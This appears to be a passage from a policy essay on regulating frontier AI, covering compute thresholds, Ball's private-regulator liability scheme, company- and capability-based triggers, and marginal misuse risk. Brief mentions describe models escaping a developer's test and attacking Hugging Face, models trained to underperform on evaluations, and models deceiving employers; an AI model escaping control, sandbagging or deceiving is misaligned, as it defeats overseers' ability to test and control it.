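Frazier and Reddie defend the argument from use more fully in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (2025). They compare a heavy Ford F-150 pickup with a small Fiat. The Ford can do more damage, but a Fiat driven by a teenager at 90 miles an hour is far more dangerous than a Ford driven carefully through town at 10. The same speed limits apply to both. Similarly, they argue, a small model that a hospital relies on may do more harm than an enormous one that never leaves the laboratory.

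Some critics of compute-based duties would rather look at a model's training data and the purpose people use it for. A model trained mostly on English-language records from North American hospitals may perform badly in a rural clinic in Africa, regardless of how much compute its developer used. Under their proposal, developers would disclose where their data came from, how old it was and which subjects it covered. An industry body or a government centre would then rate the model for particular uses, much as the video-game industry gives its products age ratings.

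Rating models for particular uses is a sensible way to prevent accidents and unfair decisions. It does less about misuse, because a criminal does not care whether a model has a good rating for his purpose. Information about training data could still help, since a model that has learned from detailed work on dangerous viruses deserves closer attention than one that hasn't. The comparison with cars is also incomplete, because traffic law takes account of the vehicle as well as the driving. American drivers, for example, need a special licence for a truck that weighs more than 26,000 pounds. Frazier and Reddie accept that high compute could prompt regulators to look more closely at a model's data and intended uses, but they object to making compute the main or only test.

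In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Milton Mueller (2024) rejects "AI" as a useful name for something to govern. He sees a single digital ecosystem of devices, networks, data and software, and argues that no new technology in it creates its own governance problems. Even if he is right, one part of an old system can need its own rules. Banks, for example, are part of a wider economy of lending and trade but have duties that their customers do not.

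Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules on use can burden many more people than rules on developers. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. Legislators in at least a dozen other states proposed the same framework. The Texas bill would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments whenever an AI system made a decision that could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan, medical care or certain other services. Because the bill also counted the small choices that lead up to a decision, a company might have had to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, where an algorithm decides who sees the ad, or before asking a chatbot to help with the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate this with a small business, but the bill exempted small businesses as users, so the example applies to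 larger ones.

Even so, the difference in numbers is large. Ball and Ramakrishnan count between five and ten American companies that develop frontier systems, while the United States has about 20,000 companies with more than 500 employees. If each of those companies spent $50,000 a year on assessments, an invented but modest figure, the total would be

20,000 × $50,000 = $1 billion a year

Ten developers would each have to spend $100 million to match it. The companies that use AI would also face questions they are badly placed to answer. An employer cannot tell whether a model learned to deceive people during training, and the model may deceive the employer too.

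This reply works against paperwork that companies must complete before anything has gone wrong, but not against the view that police should simply enforce existing laws on fraud and hacking, since enforcement places no burden on honest users. Ball's answer to that view is that if AI agents carried out 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each case separately, while the model's developer would have little or no obligation to prevent the next 10,000. Prosecution is also a poor remedy for a catastrophe, because it comes after people have died.

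Ball and Ramakrishnan agree with the critics that training compute is a poor trigger for regulation. They would instead regulate the large companies at the frontier, identified by features such as annual spending on research. Someone can therefore accept almost all of Frazier and Reddie's case against compute thresholds and still want special duties for the companies that spend the most.

### Rules go out of date and industries capture regulators

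Ball argues that a regulator would struggle even if it chose the right companies. He estimates that falling computing costs and better methods make a given capability about ten times cheaper each year. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million to build today would cost $1 million in two years, and a rule written for a few large companies would apply to small firms that cannot afford to comply. Developers also change their models almost weekly, so it may be unclear which version an official has approved.

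Legislators can partly prepare for thresholds going out of date by providing for reviews, as the EU and California did. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to go further and have a federal centre write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it up to date. Some duties will also stay relevant longer than a threshold in FLOP, which may be obsolete in three years. For example, a duty to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen will still make sense however developers build their models.

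Capture is a regulator's tendency to serve the groups it deals with instead of the public. It can happen without corruption, as when officials come to rely on what a company tells them because it understands its technology far better than they do. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for compulsory outside testing of models above a compute threshold. Some sceptics will see a warning in his position, since a large company can afford such tests more easily than a small rival can. Ball, however, thinks that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. He worries more that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could press a central AI regulator to protect their jobs from competition, for instance by requiring a licensed professional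 to review any AI output that competes with professional work.

He also doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator. In 2025 he described the US Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on AI chips as short of money and dependent on outdated computer systems, even though it has support from both parties.

### Ball's exchange

Ball's solution is to have private organisations oversee the developers while the government oversees the organisations. It would work as follows:

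1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private regulators. An applicant must have technical and legal expertise and be independent of the industry.
2. Each private regulator publishes its own standards for safety and security.
3. A developer may choose a regulator and apply for certification. No developer has to.
4. The regulator audits each developer it has certified once a year, and withdraws the certificate if the developer stops meeting the standards.
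5. While a developer is certified, nobody can sue it in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. The commission audits the private regulators from time to time and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent. Every developer that relied on that regulator then loses its protection.

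The last step is meant to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient regulator. If one company's badly supervised model causes a disaster, the other companies with the same regulator lose their protection too, so each has a reason to avoid a regulator with low standards.

The protection covers only misuse by others. If a model escaped from a developer's own test and attacked someone, as happened when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim could still sue. Ball would also consider limiting full protection to losses below a threshold such as $500 million. Above that, the protection might end, or courts might presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

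The exchange would cost some victims money. Suppose a certified developer leaves out a $1 million safeguard that would have prevented $10 million of expected harm, because its regulator's standards didn't mention it. Under ordinary negligence law the developer would have to compensate the victims, but under Ball's plan it would owe them nothing unless they could show something worse than ordinary carelessness. Ball complains that only about half the money paid out in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85 per cent in the federal programme for people injured by vaccines. That programme limits victims' right to sue vaccine makers but pays them from a fund, which Ball's plan does not provide.

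Private regulators would also depend on the companies they judge. If developers can compare prices and switch regulators, a regulator has a reason to be cheap and agreeable. The agencies that rated mortgage securities before the financial crisis of 2008 had the same incentive, because the banks that created the securities paid for the ratings. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Ball's threat of collective punishment is stronger than anything those agencies faced, but it is least credible against a regulator that has certified much of the industry, which is where it matters most. If one regulator had certified four of the five leading developers, the commission would have to remove protection from most of the industry at once, and officials might hesitate.

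Private regulators would not avoid the problem of expertise either. Ball expects that some of their staff would have to come from the AI industry and might own shares in the companies they oversee. He suggests making them sell the shares, barring recent industry employees from the regulators' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. A government agency could adopt the same rules.

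It is also unclear what a certificate would prove. Opposing a different Californian bill, business associations including the California Chamber of Commerce called the present AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent", with no full set of standards for audits or auditors. If that is right, a developer would receive immediate protection for meeting standards that experts have yet to work out. Anton Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, calls the plan strong and shares its general vision, but sees limits to it when AI becomes transformative or when national security dominates its development.

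Some of these objections apply less to a compulsory version. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes a self-regulatory organisation for AI that US officials are considering, similar to the one American stockbrokers already belong to. No frontier developer could avoid its rules by staying out. A government agency would supervise it, and a developer could appeal to that agency and then to a federal court. This keeps the private expertise Ball wants, but gives up his idea that developers should be free to choose.

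California has considered Ball's exchange but enacted only half of it. The bill it considered was SB 813, written by State Senator Jerry McNerney and sponsored by Fathom, an organisation where Ball had been a fellow. The law firm Pillsbury described an early version as a "certification shield", under which a developer could defeat certain claims by showing that an approved private body had certified its system. In another version, recorded by the legislative tracker Plural, certification created only a presumption of reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. A Senate committee held the bill back in May 2025.

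Newsom signed a very different version on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", but developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can therefore offer the audit as evidence of care, but a jury can still find the developer negligent.

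Without the shield, a developer has much less reason to volunteer, though its reputation still gives it some. Legislators elsewhere have preferred mandates. Illinois now requires large frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year, and a draft bill in Congress would require checks twice a year.

### What would prove this side wrong

Newsom asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science", so he should accept a compute threshold if tests showed that the largest models created serious dangers that smaller ones did not. Frazier and Reddie concede that compute may be a rough guide to capability in unusual cases such as synthetic biology. Their argument would fail for misuse if compute predicted how much dangerous help a model can give better than its training data and intended use did.

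Ball suggests that, once there is enough experience to test his plan, legislators could count the incidents in which certified developers' models led to injury or property damage, and hold the private regulators to a target. If certified developers did no better than the rest, the public would have given up its right to sue and gained nothing in return. He also says the benefits of today's most capable open-weight models probably outweigh the risk they add, but that this could change with the next generation.

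The argument that only the criminal is responsible is harder to test, because it is partly a moral claim. But the comparison with phone and power companies depends on the fact that those companies cannot stop most misuse without cutting off honest customers. If developers could block nearly all dangerous requests with little burden on everyone else, the comparison would fail. Anyone who still denied that developers had a duty to block them would also have to explain why a shop should check who is buying strong peroxide.

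## Whether computing power is the right trigger

Every special duty needs a trigger, a measurable fact that determines which companies or models it covers. Legislators targeting frontier AI have mostly chosen training compute, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois. The heavier duties in California's SB 53 apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

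Training compute is an easily measured proxy for how dangerous a model is, which is hard to measure. It misses some dangerous models and catches some harmless ones, so the case for using it depends on whether any other trigger would do better.

### Why legislators chose compute

The argument for compute took shape in 2024, when no known model had reached 10^26 FLOP. Matteo Pistillo and colleagues made it in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, as did Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Both papers start from scaling laws, the regular relationship between the compute a developer spends on training and the errors the model makes. For a language model, the usual measure of error is the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that

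loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is training compute. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11 per cent.

Legislators care about danger, which loss predicts less reliably than compute predicts loss. A model with lower loss can usually do more, but particular skills may appear suddenly, as arithmetic did in versions of GPT-3 at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A more capable model is usually more useful to criminals too, but that depends on what it is good at, since a model that excels at translation may be no help in making a pathogen. Heim and Koessler accept this, calling compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm.

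The advantages of using computing power as the trigger are mostly practical. A developer has to reserve chips in advance, so it knows roughly how large a training run will be before the run starts and can protect the model against theft from the first day. A regulator can check the developer's figure against a compute provider's bills. By contrast, nobody knows what a model can do before it is trained, or how many users it will have before it is released. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies without the need for a special exemption.

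Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as a first filter, like a medical screening test that is cheap enough to give to everyone and whose positive results lead to better tests before any treatment. A developer that crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator and evaluate its model, and the results would mostly decide which safeguards the model needed.

The best-known criticism, also from 2024, is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, questioned whether bigger is always better and whether a model's risk changes at a particular level of compute. She concluded that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain, and was changing too fast, to justify a fixed threshold. She called such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", a judgement that *Hardware-Level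 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes when discussing how thresholds erode. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers based partly on her essay, suggested thresholds that move over time and clearer rules for counting FLOP. Cohere sells language models, so it had an interest in the outcome, although that does not make the argument wrong.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to what thresholds are for. If compute is only a filter for deciding which models to evaluate, it does not matter much that some harmless models cross the threshold, because the evaluation will show that they are harmless. This is a good answer to half of the criticism, but it does not address dangerous models that stay below the threshold, which nobody is obliged to evaluate.

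### Reinforcement learning, inference and small models

In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan use it as their main evidence against compute thresholds. It outperformed its rivals in mathematics and coding because of how it reasoned, rather than by being far larger than GPT-4, as many people had expected of OpenAI's next leading model. It did better still with more time to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many leading models at these tasks and almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Within months o3-mini, another small model, matched the full-size o1.

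Reinforcement learning is part of training, so a law can count it. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the stages after pre-training, the first stage, usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and they advised regulators to ignore them. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 per cent of total training compute. When xAI launched Grok 4 that July, it showed a chart on which reinforcement learning took about as much compute as pre-training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the early focus on pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. SB 53 avoids that mistake by including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total.

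Adding the stages together creates a different problem, because an operation adds more ability at some stages than at others. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise ability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If a developer achieves the equivalent of a fivefold increase with only 1 per cent more compute, the total the regulator sees hardly changes.

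Inference compute is even harder to fit into a threshold. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimated that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can usually get the same performance with about a hundredth of the training compute. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times as much compute on each answer can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute. They caution that the experiments behind these figures were not designed to measure such savings.

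Because long answers are expensive, extra inference is more practical for the serious misuse that legislators worry about than for the mass market. If an ordinary answer takes 10^15 FLOP, then at the chip speed and rental prices assumed earlier, an answer that takes 1,000 times as much computation would cost between $1 and $2, and one that takes a million times as much would cost roughly $800 to $1,700. No company could afford to answer a billion everyday questions at that price, but a criminal who needs one working method of breaking into a bank might think it cheap.

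*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked 2023 order and Britain's emerging voluntary code, and concludes that no existing regime uses inference compute as a trigger. The comparison omits American state laws, but SB 53 also counts only training compute when defining a frontier model. Biden's order came closest, because it separately required companies to report very large computing clusters, whether they used them to train models or to run them. A trigger of that kind suits people who worry that a few hold the computing power many need, because it measures how much computing capacity a company controls rather than how much went into training one model.

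But a duty based on inference would be hard to administer. A training run is one long job for one known customer, whereas inference is a huge number of small requests, many sent automatically, and monitoring them intrudes on users' privacy. A more modest remedy would be to keep the training threshold and require developers to test their models with as much thinking time as a determined attacker could pay for.

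Small models can also fall below a threshold while being nearly as capable as large ones. In distillation, a developer trains a large "teacher" model and then trains a smaller "student" on the teacher's answers. Pistillo and Villalobos advise regulators to allow for compute savings of up to about tenfold from this and similar techniques, which is the difference between the American and EU thresholds. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers have good commercial reasons to distil them and may fall below the threshold without trying to avoid it.

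Legislators have two ways to deal with this. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that a student model below 10^25 FLOP could still come under the EU's AI Act, because the Act also allows classification by benchmarks and other technical tools. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 used a more mechanical rule, which included any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

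Some specialised models need little compute. MegaSyn, a program for designing drugs, normally avoids toxic molecules. When researchers set it to look for them, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly. Biden's order partly addressed this problem by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. But Pistillo and colleagues argue that a regulator may be unable to verify how much of a model's data was biological, and that a dangerous specialised model may need so little compute that any threshold low enough to include it would also include thousands of harmless ones.

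### How quickly a threshold decays

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a model that once needed C₀ needs only

C = C₀ ÷ r^t

and a tenfold fall takes

t = 1 ÷ log₁₀ r

If efficiency triples each year, the computing power needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the same drop takes about 1.3 years. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP in October 2026 would then take 10^25 by about November 2028 at the slower rate, or by early 2028 at the faster one. A developer could then reproduce it without exceeding even the EU's threshold.

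Grok-3 shows how efficiency gains affect the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. xAI released the model in February 2025 after using an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train it. Another developer could match it with 10^26 FLOP about 17 months after its release if efficiency triples each year, or about 10 months after if efficiency grows sixfold each year, and both dates have passed.

These rates are uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. A tenfold fall would take 2.2 years at the central estimate, with a range of 1.4 to 3.9. At the slowest rate in the range, nobody could match Grok-3 below California's threshold until the second half of 2027.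 *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., December 2025) put many benchmarks on a common scale and produced estimates that were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. A sixfold improvement a year is therefore a reasonable fast case to plan for. All these estimates concern general performance, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or slower.

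The leading developers stay above the threshold in the meantime, because they use better methods to build stronger models instead of cheaper copies of old ones. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the compute behind notable and frontier models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and May 2024. But new models can fall below the threshold while matching the ability of frontier models from a few years earlier. This matters only if that ability is dangerous. If it is enough to help someone make a weapon, the threshold stops covering it just as many more developers can afford it.

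A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Many of these models will be unremarkable by then. A regulator with a small staff could spend most of its time on them and have little left for the few that have new capabilities.

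It is unclear whether regulators should raise or lower the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler see a case for lowering it as efficiency improves, and a case for raising it if models of a certain size prove harmless or if the rules begin to burden small companies. Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to let regulators replace compute with another metric as well as change the threshold.

An index could adjust the threshold automatically, much as governments raise tax brackets with inflation. A law might cover any model equivalent to one trained with 10^26 FLOP using 2024 methods. Two years later, the threshold would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if efficiency had tripled each year, but 2.8 × 10^24 if it had improved sixfold each year. A company planning a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP would be exempt under the first estimate but covered under the second, and it could reasonably complain that its legal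 duties depended on a disputed statistic.

The threshold could also be relative, covering, for example, any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run so far. This would keep the number of covered models more manageable. But models would fall below the threshold as developers trained larger ones, even though those models would be as dangerous as before. Companies would also need to know the size of their rivals' largest runs, which many developers keep secret.

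### What to count

A threshold in FLOP is only as good as the rules for counting them. Suppose a developer releases a small model after a project with four parts:

| Part of the project | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training a teacher model | 8 × 10^25 |
| A training run that fails | 3 × 10^25 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1 × 10^25 |
| Training the student it releases | 2 × 10^25 |

If only the student's own training counts, the total is 2 × 10^25. The European Commission's guidelines add the synthetic data but not the teacher or the failed run, which brings it to 3 × 10^25. If everything counts, it is 1.4 × 10^26. All three totals are above the EU threshold, but only the last is above the American one. SB 53's definition mentions the original training run and later changes such as fine-tuning, but not synthetic data, teachers or failed runs.

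Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for counting everything the developer spends on a project. They think a narrow rule would encourage developers to move work into whatever the rule leaves out. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure did not include the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model whose outputs helped train V3. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by large AI companies, prefers a narrower count that excludes discarded branches and repeated calculations.

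Casper and colleagues would make two exceptions to what counts towards a developer's compute total. A developer would not have to count the compute behind models and data that others have published for free, because anyone can start from those. To stop a company from publishing a half-finished model and then leaving out its compute, regulators might still count anything the same developer had released in the previous six months or so. A developer could also leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national-security dangers, so that a company near the threshold would not skip safety tests to stay under it. It would have to justify each such exclusion in an itemised report that a regulator could audit.

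Fine-tuning needs its own rule, since developers often improve an existing model rather than build a new one. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new one if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos instead propose counting fine-tuning when it uses more than 15 per cent of the original training compute. They found that it raises general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once it reaches 14.4 per cent of that compute.

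They also worry about model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. They estimate that this saves between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute. If it saved 40 per cent, a developer that would need 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model from scratch would use only 9 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold. They propose that regulators count the saved compute too. That is logical, but the regulator would have to guess how much compute training from scratch would have used.

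Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions will multiply. If a model keeps learning after its release, should everything it does count as training? If a large model discovers a much more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a small model, does the large model's compute count toward the small one's total? States could answer differently, so a model might be above the threshold in one state and below it in another. These questions are real, but tax authorities have to settle equally artificial questions about income. A rough rule that a regulator revises each year may be good enough for a duty to notify and test, though it would be much less satisfactory as the basis for a ban.

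Deliberate avoidance mainly tempts companies near the threshold. A developer that wants the most capable model cannot easily keep all its models small because, as Heim and Koessler point out, less compute means a weaker model for any given method. To make avoidance harder for other companies, Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for compute and cost, with a developer covered if it exceeds either. A company could reduce its compute by using people's writing instead of machine-generated data, but it would spend more money, and the opposite switch would save money but use more compute. SB 1047 instead required a model to exceed both thresholds, so a company could escape coverage by staying below either one.

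### Triggers based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text for a company-level law covers any company or person that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration. A legislature could change it, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a model threshold.

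A spending threshold for each developer has several advantages over a threshold for each model. Legislators can track the leading companies more easily than changes in training methods. Setting the threshold high exempts start-ups. Developers also don't have to decide when a modified model has become a new one, because they can report at regular intervals on everything they are building.

Entity-based regulation can also address dangers that do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an efficient training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together as one system, which could be as dangerous as a single large model even though each part took less compute to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with one model that acts very capably on its own but knows little biology, and a weaker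 one that knows a great deal about pathogens. Neither may be alarming alone, but someone could combine them.

A company might try to avoid these duties by dividing its research among several subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick. Courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, labour law can treat closely linked firms as one employer, and bank regulators look at who controls a group. The trick would also be easy to notice because so few companies are at the frontier.

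The answer is persuasive about subsidiaries but less persuasive about how to count the spending. A company that sells phones, advertising and cloud services has some freedom to decide which engineers and chips count as AI research. "Research and development" therefore needs accounting rules just as "training compute" does, although auditors already have long experience with budgets.

Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves raise a more serious objection, that dangerous abilities might spread to developers well behind the leaders. They admit they have no very good answer. If only a manageable number of companies had such abilities, a second set of rules might cover them. If the abilities spread further, governments might consider strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. Governments would also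 spend heavily on making hospitals, power grids and other critical systems harder to attack. Ball and Ramakrishnan still think the leading companies would need special rules, because the newest dangers would appear there first.

A spending threshold identifies the companies most likely to create a new danger, but it does not track the danger as it spreads. That spread may be quick if costs fall as fast as Ball expects, so a spending threshold does not solve the problem of decay.

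SB 53 is already partly a company-level law, since a developer's revenue helps determine how heavy its duties are. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step, although it doesn't solve the problem of defining training compute.

### Triggers based on capability

A rule about dangerous models would ideally apply to models with dangerous capabilities. An early draft of SB 1047 came closer to this by including models likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024, judged by common benchmarks, but the final bill dropped that test. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by performance alone, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. That definition includes an efficient small model but would leave out a specialised biology model with poor general scores. It also depends on the pace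 of progress, so very few systems would meet it during a slowdown. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that proxies such as compute and spending are often easier to administer and let a company predict whether a rule will apply to it.

One weakness of any capability test is that its result is hard to predict. A developer learns the result only after training the model, when a thief may already have had weeks to steal it. Small changes in the wording of questions can alter the scores, and it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. Pistillo and colleagues add that developers could train a model to do badly on the tests that matter.

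The incentives are worse if the test determines whether the law applies. As Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, a developer would then take on new duties only if it looked for a dangerous ability and found one. Liability can discourage testing in the same way. The problem largely disappears if a measure such as compute or spending determines who must test, and the results determine only what happens next.

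The EU combines the two methods, because the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests. Officials cannot evaluate every general-purpose model, so they need a way to decide where to start. If many more companies can build leading models, officials will also find it harder to know which small ones deserve a closer look.

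*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a federal law that would initially apply to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has also spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and switch to a definition based on capabilities once the science allowed.

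### Four companies

The differences between these triggers are easiest to see with invented companies. Suppose that all four sell general-purpose models in both Europe and California.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of company | Leading AI laboratory | New company with one very large model | Technology group that runs many smaller models together | Start-up that distils and fine-tunes other companies' open-weight models |
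| Largest training run (FLOP) | 5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 |
| AI research and development last year | $8 billion | $400 million | $2 billion | $30 million |
| Of which, training | $2 billion | $95 million | $300 million | $10 million |
| Revenue last year | $15 billion | $40 million | $60 billion | $5 million |
| EU: more than 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, unless the Commission designates it |
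| SB 53: more than 10^26 FLOP | Yes, as a large developer | Yes, with lighter duties | No | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: more than $1 billion a year | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| ARI: at least 10^26 FLOP and $100 million a year | Yes | No | No | No |

Every trigger covers Alder, so the choice of trigger matters most for the others. Birch has built a model above the American threshold, but it rented its chips cheaply, and its training spending fell $5 million short of ARI's second condition. Cheaper chips would not make a dangerous model safer. Cedar spends five times as much as Birch on research, but neither SB 53 nor ARI's test applies to it because none of its models is large enough on its own.

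A legislature could use both triggers, covering any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or spends more than $1 billion on research. This seems the better design for inexpensive duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing for dangerous abilities, because including a harmless company costs little. Duties that could delay a product by months should depend on the test results, because a large budget or training run is not good enough evidence of danger.

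Dogwood is the hardest case because its model took less than a tenth of the American threshold to train, but distillation and two years of better methods could make it as capable as an older model trained with well over that threshold. A numerical trigger low enough to include Dogwood would also include a great many ordinary start-ups. Of the four rules, only the EU's could apply to the company as it stands, and only if someone at the Commission had a reason to examine its model. How much this gap in coverage matters depends on whether a model some way behind the leaders gives criminals help they could not get elsewhere.

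## How much the largest systems add to what misusers can do

A duty to prevent misuse protects the public only if the developer's system gives misusers something they would otherwise lack, so the case for special duties depends on marginal risk. Researchers have begun to measure this risk in biology by comparing volunteers who have AI with volunteers who don't. In computer security, they know more about what the models can do but have made few such comparisons.

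### How to measure marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm people would do in a year with the system, minus the harm they would do without it:

marginal risk = (A₁ × s₁ × H₁) − (A₀ × s₀ × H₀)

Here A is the number of people who attempt the harm, s is the share who succeed and H is the average harm from a success. The figures marked 1 apply with the system and those marked 0 without it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people a year attempt a certain kind of fraud, 5 per cent succeed, and each success costs the victims $1 million. The expected harm is $5 million a year. An AI system then makes the fraud easier, so 300 people attempt it and 6 per cent succeed. The expected harm rises to $18 million, so the system's marginal risk is $13 million a year, although the success rate has risen by only one percentage point. In most experiments, researchers give volunteers a fixed task and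 count how many complete it, which measures the success rate but cannot detect a rise in the number of people who try.

The result also depends on what people are assumed to have without the system. A new model may add a great deal to what they can do with the internet alone but almost nothing to what they can do with models they have already downloaded. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets the EU's AI Act as counting a danger as a systemic risk only if it is significantly greater with the most advanced models than with less advanced ones, however great it already was.

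Comparing a new model with existing ones is fair to a developer deciding whether to release it, but it can mislead a legislature deciding whether the whole industry needs rules. If each of ten releases raises criminals' chances of success by 10 per cent over the release before, every developer can truthfully report a small effect. Together they have raised the chances by a factor of

1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

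A legislature would do better to compare each new model with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do with the internet alone.

### Help with biology

The best evidence on biological weapons comes from an experiment in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the filters that normally stop dangerous requests were off.

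The volunteers worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks resembled the steps a scientist takes to build a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they produced is not known to cause disease. They received training only in safety and, before the trial, in the general use of language models. They had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

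Four of the 77 volunteers with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

However, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

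After seeing the results, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. By this estimate, AI made a volunteer about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent credible interval, which on the researchers' assumptions has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true figure, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have cut the volunteers' chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed with the internet alone, the core-task estimate implies about two more successes for every hundred people who try, with a range from two fewer to nine more.

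Other measures suggest that AI helped modestly. The volunteers with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent kept human cells growing, compared with 55 per cent of the others. But the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA and materials to use, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

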